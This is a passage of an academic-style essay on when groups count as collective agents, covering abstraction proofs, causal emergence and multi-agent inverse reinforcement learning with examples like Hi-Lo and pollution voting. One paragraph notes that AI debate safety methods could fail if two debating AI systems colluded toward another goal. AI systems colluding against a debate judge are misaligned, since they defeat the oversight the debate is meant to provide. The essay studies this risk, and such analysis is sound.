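### Members that never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. Their Proposition 16 applies when the team-level model is a strong abstraction of the member-level one and two further conditions hold:

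- Each member behind the team's decision has a decision rule that stays the same in every context.
- The value mapping for whatever the team observes before deciding is injective, meaning that it never turns two different member-level observations into the same team-level one.

The proposition states that the team is then not a non-trivial agent, whatever its utility function.

The proof compares any two contexts for the team. Because the abstraction is strong, each context results from some intervention on the member-level model. The members' rules are the same after both interventions, so the members respond to any observation in the same way. Because the mapping of observations is injective, this remains true when we translate their observations and actions into team-level terms. The consistency equation then implies that the team's rule is the same in both contexts. Since this holds for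 any two contexts, the team never adapts.

For example, the two frozen programs that always play (1,1) in Hi-Lo observe nothing before they choose, so the injectivity condition holds automatically. No strong abstraction can turn them into a team that adapts to the payoffs.

The injectivity condition excludes cases where a team seems to adapt only because the team-level model has merged different observations. Suppose two frozen programs watch a light, and both play 1 when it is orange and 0 when it is red. The team-level model calls both colors "warm". If 90% of warm lights are orange, the pair plays (1,1) in 90% of warm-light rounds. If someone changes the lamp so that only 20% are orange, the pair plays (1,1) in only 20% of those rounds. In the team-level model, the pair appears to have changed its response to warm lights, though neither program has changed. Total cholesterol creates the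 same illusion, because the heart seems to respond to it differently on different diets.

The proof also requires the team-level decision to have access to everything the members observe, a condition the proposition doesn't state. For example, two frozen programs might read the current payoff of (1,1) from a screen and play 1 if that payoff is above 1. A team-level model might include the screen but not treat it as something the team observes. If the screen shows the same number throughout each experiment, this model can still satisfy the consistency equation, but only by representing the programs' reaction to the number as a change in the team's decision rule. The team then looks like a non-trivial agent even though both members' rules are fixed. This could easily happen with language models, which can read the payoffs in their instructions.

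Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI safety methods that rely on systems opposing each other. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, and the method could fail if they worked together toward another goal. A proof that the debaters don't form a collective agent would be reassuring. But Proposition 16 shows only that a group of frozen systems won't adapt together to new circumstances. Training could already have given them fixed rules that favor each other, just as it could have taught the two programs to play (1,1).

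### Learning and the emergence of collective agents

The models describe equilibria and, as Jørgensen and colleagues note, don't naturally represent how agents learn. One advantage is that the results don't depend on how the agents reached equilibrium. But some learning agents never reach one. Suppose two players in Hi-Lo start at (0,1), and in each round both switch to the best response to the other's last choice. They alternate between (1,0) and (0,1) forever and earn nothing. Neither the team-level model nor the member-level model has a solution that matches this behavior.

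Learning also affects what we can predict when the payoffs change. In the models, the possible equilibria of the new game don't depend on the old one, but a real pair may be more likely to end up near its old equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues identify a related difficulty with counterfactual questions, which is knowing how much we can infer from the policies agents actually followed about the ones they would have followed in a different situation.

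Jørgensen and colleagues point out that real agents are often only approximately rational. They suggest either using a looser rationality relation or accepting a team-level model whose predictions are close but not exact. They take the second approach in a simulation of countries that vote on pollution.

The paper doesn't give a general theory of when collective agents emerge. Proposition 16 gives conditions under which a group won't be a non-trivial agent, but a group that doesn't meet them may still not be one. For example, best-responding members in Hi-Lo adapt to the payoffs but don't form a single agent that maximizes the reward. For now, finding out whether a particular group forms an agent requires proposing a team-level model and checking it against the members' behavior.

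## Whether one level can predict better, and whether both can be right

A simple argument suggests that a team's goal can never help us predict anything:

1. What the members do fixes what the team does.
2. A complete member-level model therefore never predicts the team's behavior worse than a team-level model.
3. Ascribing a goal to the team therefore adds nothing.

In Hi-Lo, the members' behavior determines the team's because the joint action consists of the two members' choices. Firms are more complicated, since two firms with identical staff could charge different prices if they used different pricing software. But if we count the software and the rule book along with the staff, it is hard to see what else could make one firm act differently from the other.

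The claim about prediction is also true, provided that a complete model is one that gives the right probabilities for every state the members could be in. Anyone with such a model can work out the team's state from the members' states, and then make any forecast that a team-level model would make. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, makes this point about physical systems. In information theory, it follows from the data processing inequality,

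I(M; Y) ≥ I(f(M); Y),

where M is the members' state, f(M) is the team's state and Y is whatever we want to predict. I is mutual information, the average amount that learning one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another.

But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the same reasoning would imply that the members' goals add nothing either, since a person's neurons fix what the person does. A fact is also no less true because we can work it out from others. Aaronson is a reductionist, but he accepts both that his nose consists of particles obeying physical laws and that he scratched it because it itched. At most, the argument shows that someone with a complete member-level model, and unlimited time to use it, could do without the team's goal.

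### Limited data and changing staff

Real observers have to estimate their models from limited records. Suppose ten employees each watch one market indicator, and the firm's price is a weighted sum of the ten indicators plus random variation with variance 1. A member-level model has to estimate ten weights. A team-level model relates the price to a single index of demand, so it has one weight to estimate, but it misses some of what the staff respond to. This raises the variance it can't explain to 1.3. If the indicators are normally distributed around zero and we estimate the weights by least squares, the expected squared error of a new forecast is

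v(n − 1)/(n − k − 1),

where v is the unexplained variance, n is the number of months on record and k is the number of weights.

| Months on record | Error of member-level model | Error of team-level model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.11 | 1.37 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 1.31 |

The member-level model has exactly the right form, yet it predicts worse until there are 41 months of data.

Jørgensen and colleagues give three other reasons to use a team-level model. The members may be a black box, so we can't simulate how they would respond to something new. Computing an equilibrium among many members may take too long. And we may want to ask a question about whole groups, such as how one country would react to another's policy, without saying which citizens would do what.

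A team-level model can also stay accurate after the members are replaced. Suppose that at the earlier firm, which charges 50 to maximize its profit, Ana proposes prices 10 too high, and Ben, who knows this, takes 10 off. Chen and Dara then replace them. Chen proposes prices 5 too low, and Dara learns to add 5. The firm still charges 50, and still switches to 25 when customers become twice as sensitive to price. The model of the firm as a profit maximizer therefore still predicts its prices, although a model of Ana's and Ben's habits no longer applies.

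A defender of the original argument can correctly reply that a complete model would have included how the firm hires people and how Dara learns from mistakes. But such a model would have to cover everyone who might ever join the firm, and no one will build one that large.

But a pattern that survives a change of staff isn't always evidence of a team-level goal. Suppose a pair plays (0,0) in Hi-Lo and we replace the players one at a time. Each newcomer chooses 0 because they expect the other player to choose 0. After both players have been replaced, the pair still plays (0,0), even though (1,1) would give both a higher payoff. The firm provides better evidence because its new staff also responded correctly when the market changed.

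### Causes at the higher level

Even if a team-level description is useful, we might doubt that anything at the team level causes what happens. Philosophers have mostly debated this kind of doubt in relation to minds and brains. In *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, List and Menzies (2008) examine the principle behind it. The principle applies when a higher-level property F depends on a physical property F\*, so that F cannot change unless the physical facts do. According to the principle, if F\* is enough to cause an effect G, then F cannot also cause G.

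Suppose a firm's five-member committee votes on whether to cut the price, and a cut needs three votes. F is the fact that a majority voted for the cut, F\* is the exact list of who voted which way, and G is the cut. According to the principle, F\* causes G and F does not.

List and Menzies reply that a cause has to make a difference, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause does and would not have occurred without it. Suppose four members voted for the cut and one voted against. If one of them had voted differently, the list of votes would have changed, but there would still have been a majority and a cut, so the majority made a difference and the exact list did not. Now suppose the vote was three to two, with one of the three wavering and everyone else certain. The most likely change to the list would have removed the majority, so both the list and the majority made a difference. List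 and Menzies conclude that whether the exclusion principle holds depends on the facts of the case. When it does hold, it can favor the higher level, as in the four-to-one vote.

The philosopher James Woodward reaches a similar view from an interventionist account, in which one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Many variables can pass this test for the same effect, so Woodward adds that some causes are more proportional to the effect than others. A proportional cause includes the details that matter to the effect and no others. Five people can vote in 32 ways, 16 of which produce a cut, so the exact list of votes contains a lot of detail that makes no difference to the price.

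*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) objects that interventionism recommends explanations at the wrong level, either too low or so high that they are almost vacuous. Both problems can arise for the committee. Suppose we choose a variable with only two values, Monday's exact list of votes and a unanimous vote against. Each value leads to a different price, so the detailed explanation looks perfectly proportional. We could rule out that explanation by requiring the variable to cover every possibility. But a manager's order or a software fault could also have lowered the price. To cover these too, the variable would have to be "something happened that lowered the price", which explains almost nothing.

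In response to such criticisms, *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) reformulates proportionality and adds the idea of conditional irrelevance. For example, once we know that a majority voted for the cut, it makes no further difference who was in the majority. *Autonomy generalised* extends this idea to cases where only some details are irrelevant. If the cut were larger whenever the sales director supported it, we would also need to know how the director voted, but not who else was in the majority.

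Conditional irrelevance rules out explanations that are too low-level, because the exact list adds nothing once we know about the majority. It doesn't rule out the empty explanation "something lowered the price", because nothing else matters once we know that. We also need a rule like the one Kenton and colleagues use, that the value of one variable must never logically rule out a value of another. "Something lowered the price" breaks this rule because it implies that the price fell. A goal made to fit the behavior, such as "charge whatever we charge", is empty in the same way.

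### Hoel's causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has developed a theory in which a simplified model can contain more causal information than the detailed one. This seems to contradict the data processing inequality. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a measure called effective information. We set a system to each of its n states equally often, and measure how much our choice tells us about the next state:

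EI = (1/n) Σ D(next state after setting s ‖ E).

The sum runs over all states s, and E is the average distribution of the next state over all n settings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Hoel's example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads to any of those seven with probability 1/7, and the eighth always leads to itself. We could think of a shop where one of seven employees, picked at random each day, serves the customers. The eighth state is that the shop has closed for good. E gives each state a probability of 1/8, so setting the system to one of the first seven yields log₂(8/7) = 0.19 bits of information, and setting it to the eighth yields log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The average is

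EI = (7 × 0.19 + 3)/8 = 0.54 bits.

If we group the first seven states together as "open", then open leads to open and closed leads to closed, so the two-state model has 1 bit of effective information. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence and compares the grouping to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages but more reliably.

Aaronson replies that the gain comes from changing the distribution of interventions. If we set each of the eight states equally often, the shop is open in 7/8 of the trials. But the calculation for the grouped model sets it to open only half the time. The gain disappears if both models use the same distribution:

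| How we set the starting state | Eight-state model | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Open and closed equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Eberhardt and Lee also object that the uniform distribution has nothing to do with the system under study. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, reports the related concern that there is no empirical reason to prefer the uniform distribution to any other.

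Eberhardt and Lee add that interventions on Hoel's grouped states can be ambiguous, because Hoel defines them as averages over the detailed states. In Hi-Lo, for example, suppose we group the three joint actions other than (1,1) into "anything else". Setting the pair to "anything else" then gives an average reward of 1/3, but each of the three joint actions gives a reward of either 1 or 0.

Hoel had anticipated part of this criticism, suggesting that interventions that are uniform over the grouped states might occur in nature. In *a primer on causal emergence*, he replies to Aaronson that matching the distributions would have absurd results. For example, to find out how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of microscopic states in each, when in practice experimenters try both positions equally often. He thinks a better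 criticism is that nobody has proved that effective information is the right measure of causation.

The light switch example shows why it makes sense to test a switch without counting its atoms. But to compare two models' predictions, we have to test both on the same interventions, and the detailed model never does worse on those.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory so that it no longer needs a uniform distribution, although he still recommends one. It now builds on two properties that, he argues, underlie many measures of causation. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable effect, and specificity is high when different states have different effects. With H for entropy, the score for a model with n states is

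(1 − average H(next state | s)/log₂ n) + H(E)/log₂ n − 1.

The eight-state model of the shop scores 0.18 and the two-state model scores 1. If we give the open state a weight of 7/8, as Aaronson wants, the two-state model's score falls to 0.54, which is still higher. But the two models are scored on different tasks. The eight-state model loses points for failing to predict which employee will serve tomorrow. The two-state model only has to predict whether the shop will be open, and the eight-state model can predict that perfectly too.

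Hoel might accept this, since he distinguishes prediction from causation. In his example, the positions and speeds of all the particles in a room would predict a thermostat's reading. The temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles wasn't, because many others would have produced the same reading. This is close to the argument about the committee, and it supports higher-level causes without implying that higher-level models predict better.

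The revised theory also no longer identifies a single best level. Instead, it measures what each level adds to the levels below it. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, apply this to every possible grouping of a system's states. In one five-state system, only five of the 52 possible groupings add anything. Jansma and Hoel still use a separate uniform distribution at each level, as does *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026).

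### What "best predicts" has to specify

To say which model of a team predicts best, we need to specify four things:

- The variables, both those the model can use and those it must predict. A model that predicts only whether the shop will be open shouldn't get credit for avoiding mistakes about who will serve.
- The interventions, including how often each one happens and how precisely we can carry it out. If most of the tests are payoff tables where the team optimum is the only equilibrium, the team-level model of Hi-Lo will look almost perfect. *Causal Geometry* (2020) illustrates the role of precision by comparing a dimmer with an on/off switch. The dimmer has more effective information when errors are small, but the switch has more when errors are so large that the middle positions are useless.
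- The scoring rule. Jørgensen and colleagues use squared error in one application and expect a measure based on probabilities to suit others.
- The cost of the model, in data and computation. With 20 months of records the firm's team-level model was better, and with 200 it was worse.

The choice of scoring rule alone can change which model predicts better. Suppose many pairs play Hi-Lo, with 90% playing (1,1) and the rest playing (0,0). A team-level model predicts (1,1) every time, while a member-level model gives each of the two equilibria a probability of 1/2. If we score the predicted reward by squared error, the team-level model does better, with an average error of 0.1 compared with 0.25. If we instead score each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, the member-level model does better. It loses 0.69 nats per pair, while the team-level model's loss becomes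 infinite the first time a pair plays (0,0), because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.

### Goals at both levels

A goal in one model can be real even if another model predicts better. "The pair pursues the highest reward" and "each member gives a best response" are both true of a pair that moves to the team optimum whenever the payoffs change. Only the second is true of a pair whose members give best responses but stay at (0,0) when (1,1) pays 10. A team-level model and a member-level model contradict each other only if they predict different results for the same intervention.

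In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit is interested in systems where it is useful to treat both layers as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. He calls the whole a superagent and its parts subagents. He doesn't have a satisfactory account of what makes a group a superagent, and in practice uses Dennett's test of whether treating the group as an agent helps with prediction.

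We may need the goals of both layers to predict what happens when they conflict. One of Kulveit's examples is a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal because loyalty would serve its other goals. An employee may want to leave for a better job. We can predict from the employee's goal that they will resign if a rival offers more money, and from the corporation's goal that it will offer bonuses for staying and have someone else learn the job in case the bonuses fail.

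Kulveit thinks such systems lack a good mathematical theory. He wants one that represents wholes and parts as the same type of object, so a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't qualify. It should also let each layer have its own beliefs and have goals about the other layer. The abstraction framework of Jørgensen and colleagues meets part of this request because it defines an agent the same way at both levels. But it compares two separate models, so it doesn't directly describe a corporation acting on its own employees.

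A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketches a simple model in which the members have intentions but the group does not. In this model, a choice shows intent if some utility function and some beliefs would make it the single best option. Two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and both choose to flip. Flipping could be the single best option for each player, for instance if the player wants the two results to match and expects the other to defeat any predictable choice. But it can't be the single best option for the pair, because two flips produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time. Their expected utility is the average of the four results' utilities, so the pair could always do at least as well by picking the best result directly.

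If both players choose heads instead, the pair and each player pass the test, though passing is easy when the test allows any utility function.

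## Inferring goals from the behavior of a group

MEG measures how well a candidate goal predicts behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, is instead a way to find out what goal a system is pursuing. An observer watches an agent act and looks for a reward the agent could be maximizing.

Even for one agent, behavior doesn't settle the answer. Suppose an agent chooses option A 88% of the time and option B 12% of the time. If it chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(η × reward), where η measures how reliably it favors the better option, then

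r(A) − r(B) = (1/η) log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2/η.

The observer learns only the difference between the two rewards, and needs to know η to learn even that.

Many more rewards fit when the agent makes a series of decisions. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that an agent's best policy stays the same if we replace its reward r with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, s′ is the next state, γ is the agent's discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. For example, suppose an agent gets 10 for leaving a maze. If it doesn't discount the future, we could also give it 1 for each step toward the exit and take away 1 for each step back. These extras add up to the same total on every route to the exit, so they don't affect which route is best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for a noisy agent in fixed surroundings, the only other changes that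 leave behavior the same are to the rewards for things that never happen. More data doesn't help, because two rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same data, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains.

### Three readings of (1,1)

In a group, a member's best action depends on what the others do. Its behavior is therefore evidence about its reward only if we assume something about how it responds to them. Suppose a pair always plays (1,1) in Hi-Lo. There are at least three explanations:

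- Both players want the shared reward.
- Each player has a private taste for action 1 and ignores the other.
- One player, the leader, has a taste for action 1, and the other imitates the leader. The rules don't allow the imitator to see the leader's choice, but a record of the choices wouldn't reveal a glimpse.

The following interventions distinguish them, provided that the players have time to adapt.

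| Intervention | Shared reward | Two private tastes | Leader and imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one player with someone who always plays 0 | The other switches to 0 | The other still plays 1 | An imitator switches to 0, a leader doesn't |
| Raise the payoff of (0,1) to 3 | The first player switches to 0, the second still plays 1 | Both still play 1 | Both still play 1 |
| Delay one player's choice | Both still play 1 | Both still play 1 | If the leader is late, the imitator has nothing to copy |

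Replacing a partner, which AI researchers also do with trained teams, distinguishes a shared reward from private tastes. It may not distinguish a shared reward from imitation, because an imitator would also switch to 0. Changing the joint payoff does distinguish those two, because an imitator never settles on a mismatch. Delaying each player in turn distinguishes imitation from private tastes without adding a new player.

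None of these interventions shows whether a pair that wants the shared reward is one agent or two. When the reward for (0,1) is 3, a single controller and two best-responding members both move from (1,1) to (0,1).

### Inferring one reward for the team

In 2010, Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from one agent to several by assuming a central controller. The controller chooses the joint action that maximizes a weighted sum of the members' rewards. If it chooses a\* in every state, the rewards must satisfy

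(P(a\*) − P(a)) (I − P(a\*))⁻¹ θ ≥ 0 for every other joint action a.

P(a) is the matrix of probabilities that joint action a leads from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix. θ is the weighted sum of the members' rewards in each state, measured relative to their long-run averages. Under the condition, the controller could never gain by switching to a for one step. The matrix I − P(a\*) has no inverse, so Natarajan and colleagues multiply P(a\*) by a number slightly below 1. Setting θ to zero always satisfies the condition, so they look for rewards that make the chosen action beat the second-best by a wide margin, and they penalize large rewards.

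Their test simulated traffic signals at four intersections. Each signal had 81 possible states, which makes about 43 million combinations across the four, so they gave the signals equal weights and solved a separate problem for each. The learned policy grew more like the demonstrations until it had about 8,000 examples. After that it diverged from them, and it kept traffic lighter than the demonstrators had.

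The demonstrators were four hand-written lists of rules, one per signal, with no central controller. The lighter traffic shows that the inferred reward was a good objective for running the signals, but it isn't evidence that the original signals were pursuing it together.

In Hi-Lo, assuming that there is a controller is equivalent to assuming that the pair's choice is the team optimum. If the pair plays (1,1), the observer concludes that U(1,1) is at least as high as each of the other three payoffs. If the pair is stuck at (0,0), the observer wrongly concludes that (0,0) is best.

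### Inferring one reward for each member

The alternative is to assume that the members are in equilibrium and infer a separate reward for each. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how little one equilibrium reveals. Applied to Hi-Lo, their reasoning gives just two conditions when the pair plays (1,1):

U₁(1,1) ≥ U₁(0,1) and U₂(1,1) ≥ U₂(1,0).

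These conditions constrain only four of the eight numbers in the players' payoff tables, and the other four could be anything. Unlike the controller assumption, the conditions allow both players to prefer (0,0). In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, two players hunt a stag together. Their behavior also fits a game in which hunting different animals is an equilibrium, although it wasn't one in the original game. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the inferred rewards to fit every equilibrium of the original game, but finding even one equilibrium can be computationally intractable.

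Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a noisy kind of equilibrium so that members can make mistakes. In a one-round game, imagine the members repeatedly taking turns to revise their actions, each choosing with probability

P(aᵢ | others' actions) ∝ exp(λ rᵢ(aᵢ, others' actions)).

The equilibrium is the long-run distribution of joint actions. Its formula is usually too hard to compute, so Yu and colleagues fit a model of how each member responds to the others' observed actions and add up the log probabilities. They prove that with enough data this leads to the same rewards as fitting the joint distribution. In practice, they train one network to imitate each member and another to learn that member's reward by trying to distinguish the imitation from the demonstrations.

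In one simulated task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The trained experts scored −43.2 and random agents −391.3. Agents trained by the new method scored −47.5, compared with −52.8 for an earlier imitation method. The new method inferred highly correlated rewards for the three agents, even though it was given no information that they were cooperating.

This is some evidence that such a method can discover a shared reward, but not that it can tell a team from its members. In a one-round game with a shared reward U, the equilibrium gives each joint action a probability proportional to exp(λU), and a single noisy agent choosing the joint action would produce the same probabilities. With λ = 1, for example, a pair in Hi-Lo would play (1,1) 61% of the time, (0,0) 22% of the time and each mismatch 8% of the time.

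### Which rewards the data can identify

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies all the payoffs that fit an observed equilibrium. Payoffs of zero always fit, much as a constant utility function does in the triviality objection. Unless the game must be zero-sum, any payoff table that fits the first player can be paired with any that fits the second. An observed equilibrium therefore can't show that two players have the same reward.

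Barbara and colleagues also show that the set of payoffs consistent with the players' behavior can change abruptly. If a player in Hi-Lo always plays 1 in an exact equilibrium, 1 must be at least as good as 0. But if the player chooses 0 once in a million rounds, the two must be equally good. No fixed number of observations can always distinguish these cases, so they also study approximate equilibria, where small mistakes change the inferred payoffs less drastically.

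Noisy choices can reveal more, because their frequencies depend on how much better one action is than another. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, prove exactly when they identify the payoffs, under these assumptions:

- The game has two players, with m and n actions, and one player's gain is the other's loss.
- The payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the joint action, Q(a,b) = θ·φ(a,b), with unknown weights θ.
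- The players are in a quantal response equilibrium: each chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(η × average payoff), given the other's strategy.
- The observer knows η and both players' strategies, μ and ν.

Each action other than a player's first then gives a linear equation for θ. For the first player, the equations are

Σ_b ν(b) [φ(a,b) − φ(1,b)]·θ = (1/η) log(μ(a)/μ(1)), for a = 2, …, m,

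and the second player provides n − 1 similar ones. The theorem states that θ is unique if and only if the matrix of coefficients has rank d. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2, so a game with two actions each can reveal at most two weights.

A shared reward changes only a sign in the second player's equations, so the same condition applies to Hi-Lo. Suppose the observer knows that mismatches pay 0 and wants to find x, the payoff of (1,1), and y, the payoff of (0,0). With η = 1, each player chooses 1 about 80.4% of the time. Both players' equations turn out to be

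0.804x − 0.196y = 1.412.

The true payoffs, x = 2 and y = 1, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 2.49 and y = 3, so the observer can't tell which joint action is the team optimum. A second player doesn't help, because equally noisy players choose 1 equally often in this game and so provide the same equation.

In an example from Freihaut and Ramponi, the players differ in how noisy they are, and choose Stag 78% and 89% of the time. The observer can use these rates to write two different equations and solve for how much a player gains by matching a partner who hunts stag (about 3) or hare (about 1). But the observer must know how noisy each player is. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives conditions for inferring the noise level and the reward together in competitive games, once the overall size of the reward is fixed.

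Freihaut and Ramponi also show that the reward in a zero-sum game is identifiable up to a constant if it is the sum of two parts, each depending on only one player's action. Under such a reward, a player's best action never depends on what the other does. The condition would therefore fit two players who each have a private taste for certain actions, but it excludes Hi-Lo, where each player's best action depends on the other's.

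### Changing the partner's policy

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a noisy follower who responds to it. They prove that in some games, watching the follower respond to one fixed policy doesn't reveal enough about the follower's reward, whichever policy the leader uses. A leader who relied on the inferred reward could still do worse than necessary, by an amount that doesn't shrink with more data.

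Their solution is for the leader to try different policies. In Hi-Lo with η = 1, if the leader always plays 1, a follower who wants the shared reward will choose 1 with probability 88%. So will a follower who gets 2 from choosing 1 regardless of what the leader plays. If the leader switches to 0, the first follower will choose 1 only 27% of the time, while the second will still choose it 88% of the time.

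Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly picks the policy expected to reveal the most about the follower's reward. After K rounds, the leader's loss from errors in the inferred reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, and the researchers prove that no algorithm can have a better rate in the hardest cases. In simulations of rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat the alternatives, including some that could observe equilibrium play directly.

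Even after seeing how a player responds to every possible partner policy, an observer who changes only that policy may be unable to tell which of two outcomes the player prefers. Suppose the first player in Hi-Lo gets an extra 5 whenever the second plays 0. The first player now prefers (0,0), which pays 6, to (1,1), which pays 2. But the extra 5 doesn't depend on the first player's choice, so that player will respond to every partner exactly as before.

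Assuming a shared reward solves this problem, because the second player's responses then show how much that player's choice is worth to both. However, the assumption can be wrong even when it fits all the responses. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a shared reward equal to the game's potential would lead to the same responses as the players' real payoffs, because when a player switches, the potential changes by as much as that player's own payoff. An observer who assumed a shared reward would conclude that the pair wants mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation.

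### Who is cooperating with whom

In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) take the rewards as known and infer the structure of the group. They use inverse planning, which predicts what the agents would do under each possible structure and compares those predictions with what the agents did.

They build the structures from two kinds of planning. In joint planning, the members of a team act as if a single agent controlled them all and maximized the sum of their rewards. In best response, an agent maximizes its own reward and treats the others' policies as part of its surroundings. The two can be combined, so that one agent responds to two others who are working together against it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each structure:

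P(structure | actions) ∝ P(structure) × Π P(action at time t | state at time t, structure).

Shum and colleagues tested the method with nine animated scenes in which three hunters moved around a grid containing two stags and two hares. A hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point, but catching a stag took at least two hunters, who split 20 points. Thirty-seven people in the United States watched the scenes and rated whether each pair of hunters was cooperating at three moments in each scene, which yielded 81 average ratings.

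The model's inferences closely matched these ratings, often after a single move. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one went for a hare, and both the model's inferences and the participants' ratings changed. The participants were generally less confident than the model, but in one scene they recognized cooperation sooner. In a second experiment, participants predicted the hunters' next moves. The correlation between their predictions and the model's was above 0.7, and a level-k model without joint planning did worse.

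These results show that the model recognizes teams much as people do, but people can be wrong about who is cooperating. Because hunters had to converge to catch a stag, a simple rule based on distance might match many of the ratings. Shum and colleagues suggest testing scenes where teammates don't need to converge.

In Hi-Lo, observing (1,1) would provide this method with little evidence about the structure, because joint planning and a best response to a partner who chooses at random both lead to 1. Neither explains a pair at (0,0), so the observer would have to add another possibility, such as a best response to a partner who always plays 0.

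The number of possible team structures also grows quickly with the number of agents. There are five ways to divide three agents into teams and 115,975 ways to divide ten. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines inverse planning with language models, an approach that might help by suggesting a few plausible structures to test. The answer would still depend on whether the suggestions included the right structure.

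### Do these methods discover the level or assume it?

Most of these methods assume in advance whether a goal belongs to the team or to its members. Natarajan and colleagues assume a controller, and Yu and colleagues assume separate members. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) treats cooperative and equilibrium play as separate inverse problems, so the analyst has to choose between them first. Shum and colleagues come closest to discovering where the goal belongs, because they compare joint and individual planning on the same behavior.

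We can make a similar comparison in Hi-Lo if we know the reward and the noise level. With η = 1, two players in a quantal response equilibrium choose independently, so they play (1,1) 65% of the time, (0,0) 4% and each mismatch 16%. A single noisy agent would play (0,0) 22% of the time and each mismatch 8%. If the players do choose independently, the odds in favor of the member-level model will typically reach about 1,000 to 1 after 40 rounds. The comparison wouldn't work if the members responded to each other in turn, as in Yu and colleagues' equilibrium, because the two models would then make identical predictions.

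Correlation between the players' choices does not establish that they have a common goal either, because private recommendations from a common source may be enough to coordinate them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates this with chicken, a game in which the players' interests conflict. Suppose a mediator picks a joint action at random and tells each player only their own part of it. With the right probabilities, neither player has a reason to disobey, and their combined payoff averages 10.5, more than in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

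The comparison also fails if the observer can choose any utility function for the team. A single noisy controller can reproduce any probability distribution over the four joint actions if each one's utility is the logarithm of its probability. When the players choose independently, this utility is the sum of one term for each player's action. A controller who values each player's choice of 1 separately therefore behaves exactly like two players with private tastes for 1, even if someone fixes one player's choice.

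## Whether countries, households and ant colonies respond as one agent

Researchers have also tested one-agent models on groups much larger than the pair in Hi-Lo. The evidence comes from a simulation for countries and from real behavior for households and ant colonies. In each case, a change in what the members want, receive or can choose from lets us check whether the group responds as a single agent would.

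### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest country to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen.

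An intervention lowers a by a different amount for each citizen, as a tax or a campaign might. The countries then settle into a new equilibrium, which depends on the voting rule:

- Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their a, b and d, and the country picks the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens. Payments to and from citizens give them a reason to report honestly.
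- Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote, so that as many citizens want more pollution as want less.
- Under the random dictator rule, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and that citizen's utility function decides the level.

The one-agent model gives each country a single utility function of the same form as a citizen's, with A, B and D in place of a, b and d. If every country gives a best response to the others, then country c pollutes

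q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q,

where α_c = A_c/B_c measures how much the country wants to pollute and δ_c = D_c/B_c measures how much it cuts back as the world total rises.

To estimate δ for a country, Jørgensen and colleagues changed preferences ten times, each time only in the other four countries, and fitted a line to the results. For random dictators, they instead used the average of the citizens' own ratios, because the lottery would have biased the line. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to work out every country's α from the changes to all 1,000 citizens, and tested it on 500 new interventions. The baseline is a forecast that the intervention has no effect.

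| Voting rule | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

These are average absolute errors in q, summed over the five countries. For comparison, total pollution under VCG before any intervention is about 8.3 if a, b and d take their average values.

The model was certain to fit VCG. Adding up the utilities of a country's citizens gives a function of exactly the same form, with A as the sum of the a's and likewise for the other parameters. Under VCG the country maximizes this function, so it is one agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from the network's estimates of α. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule unrealistic and included it as a simple case with a known answer.

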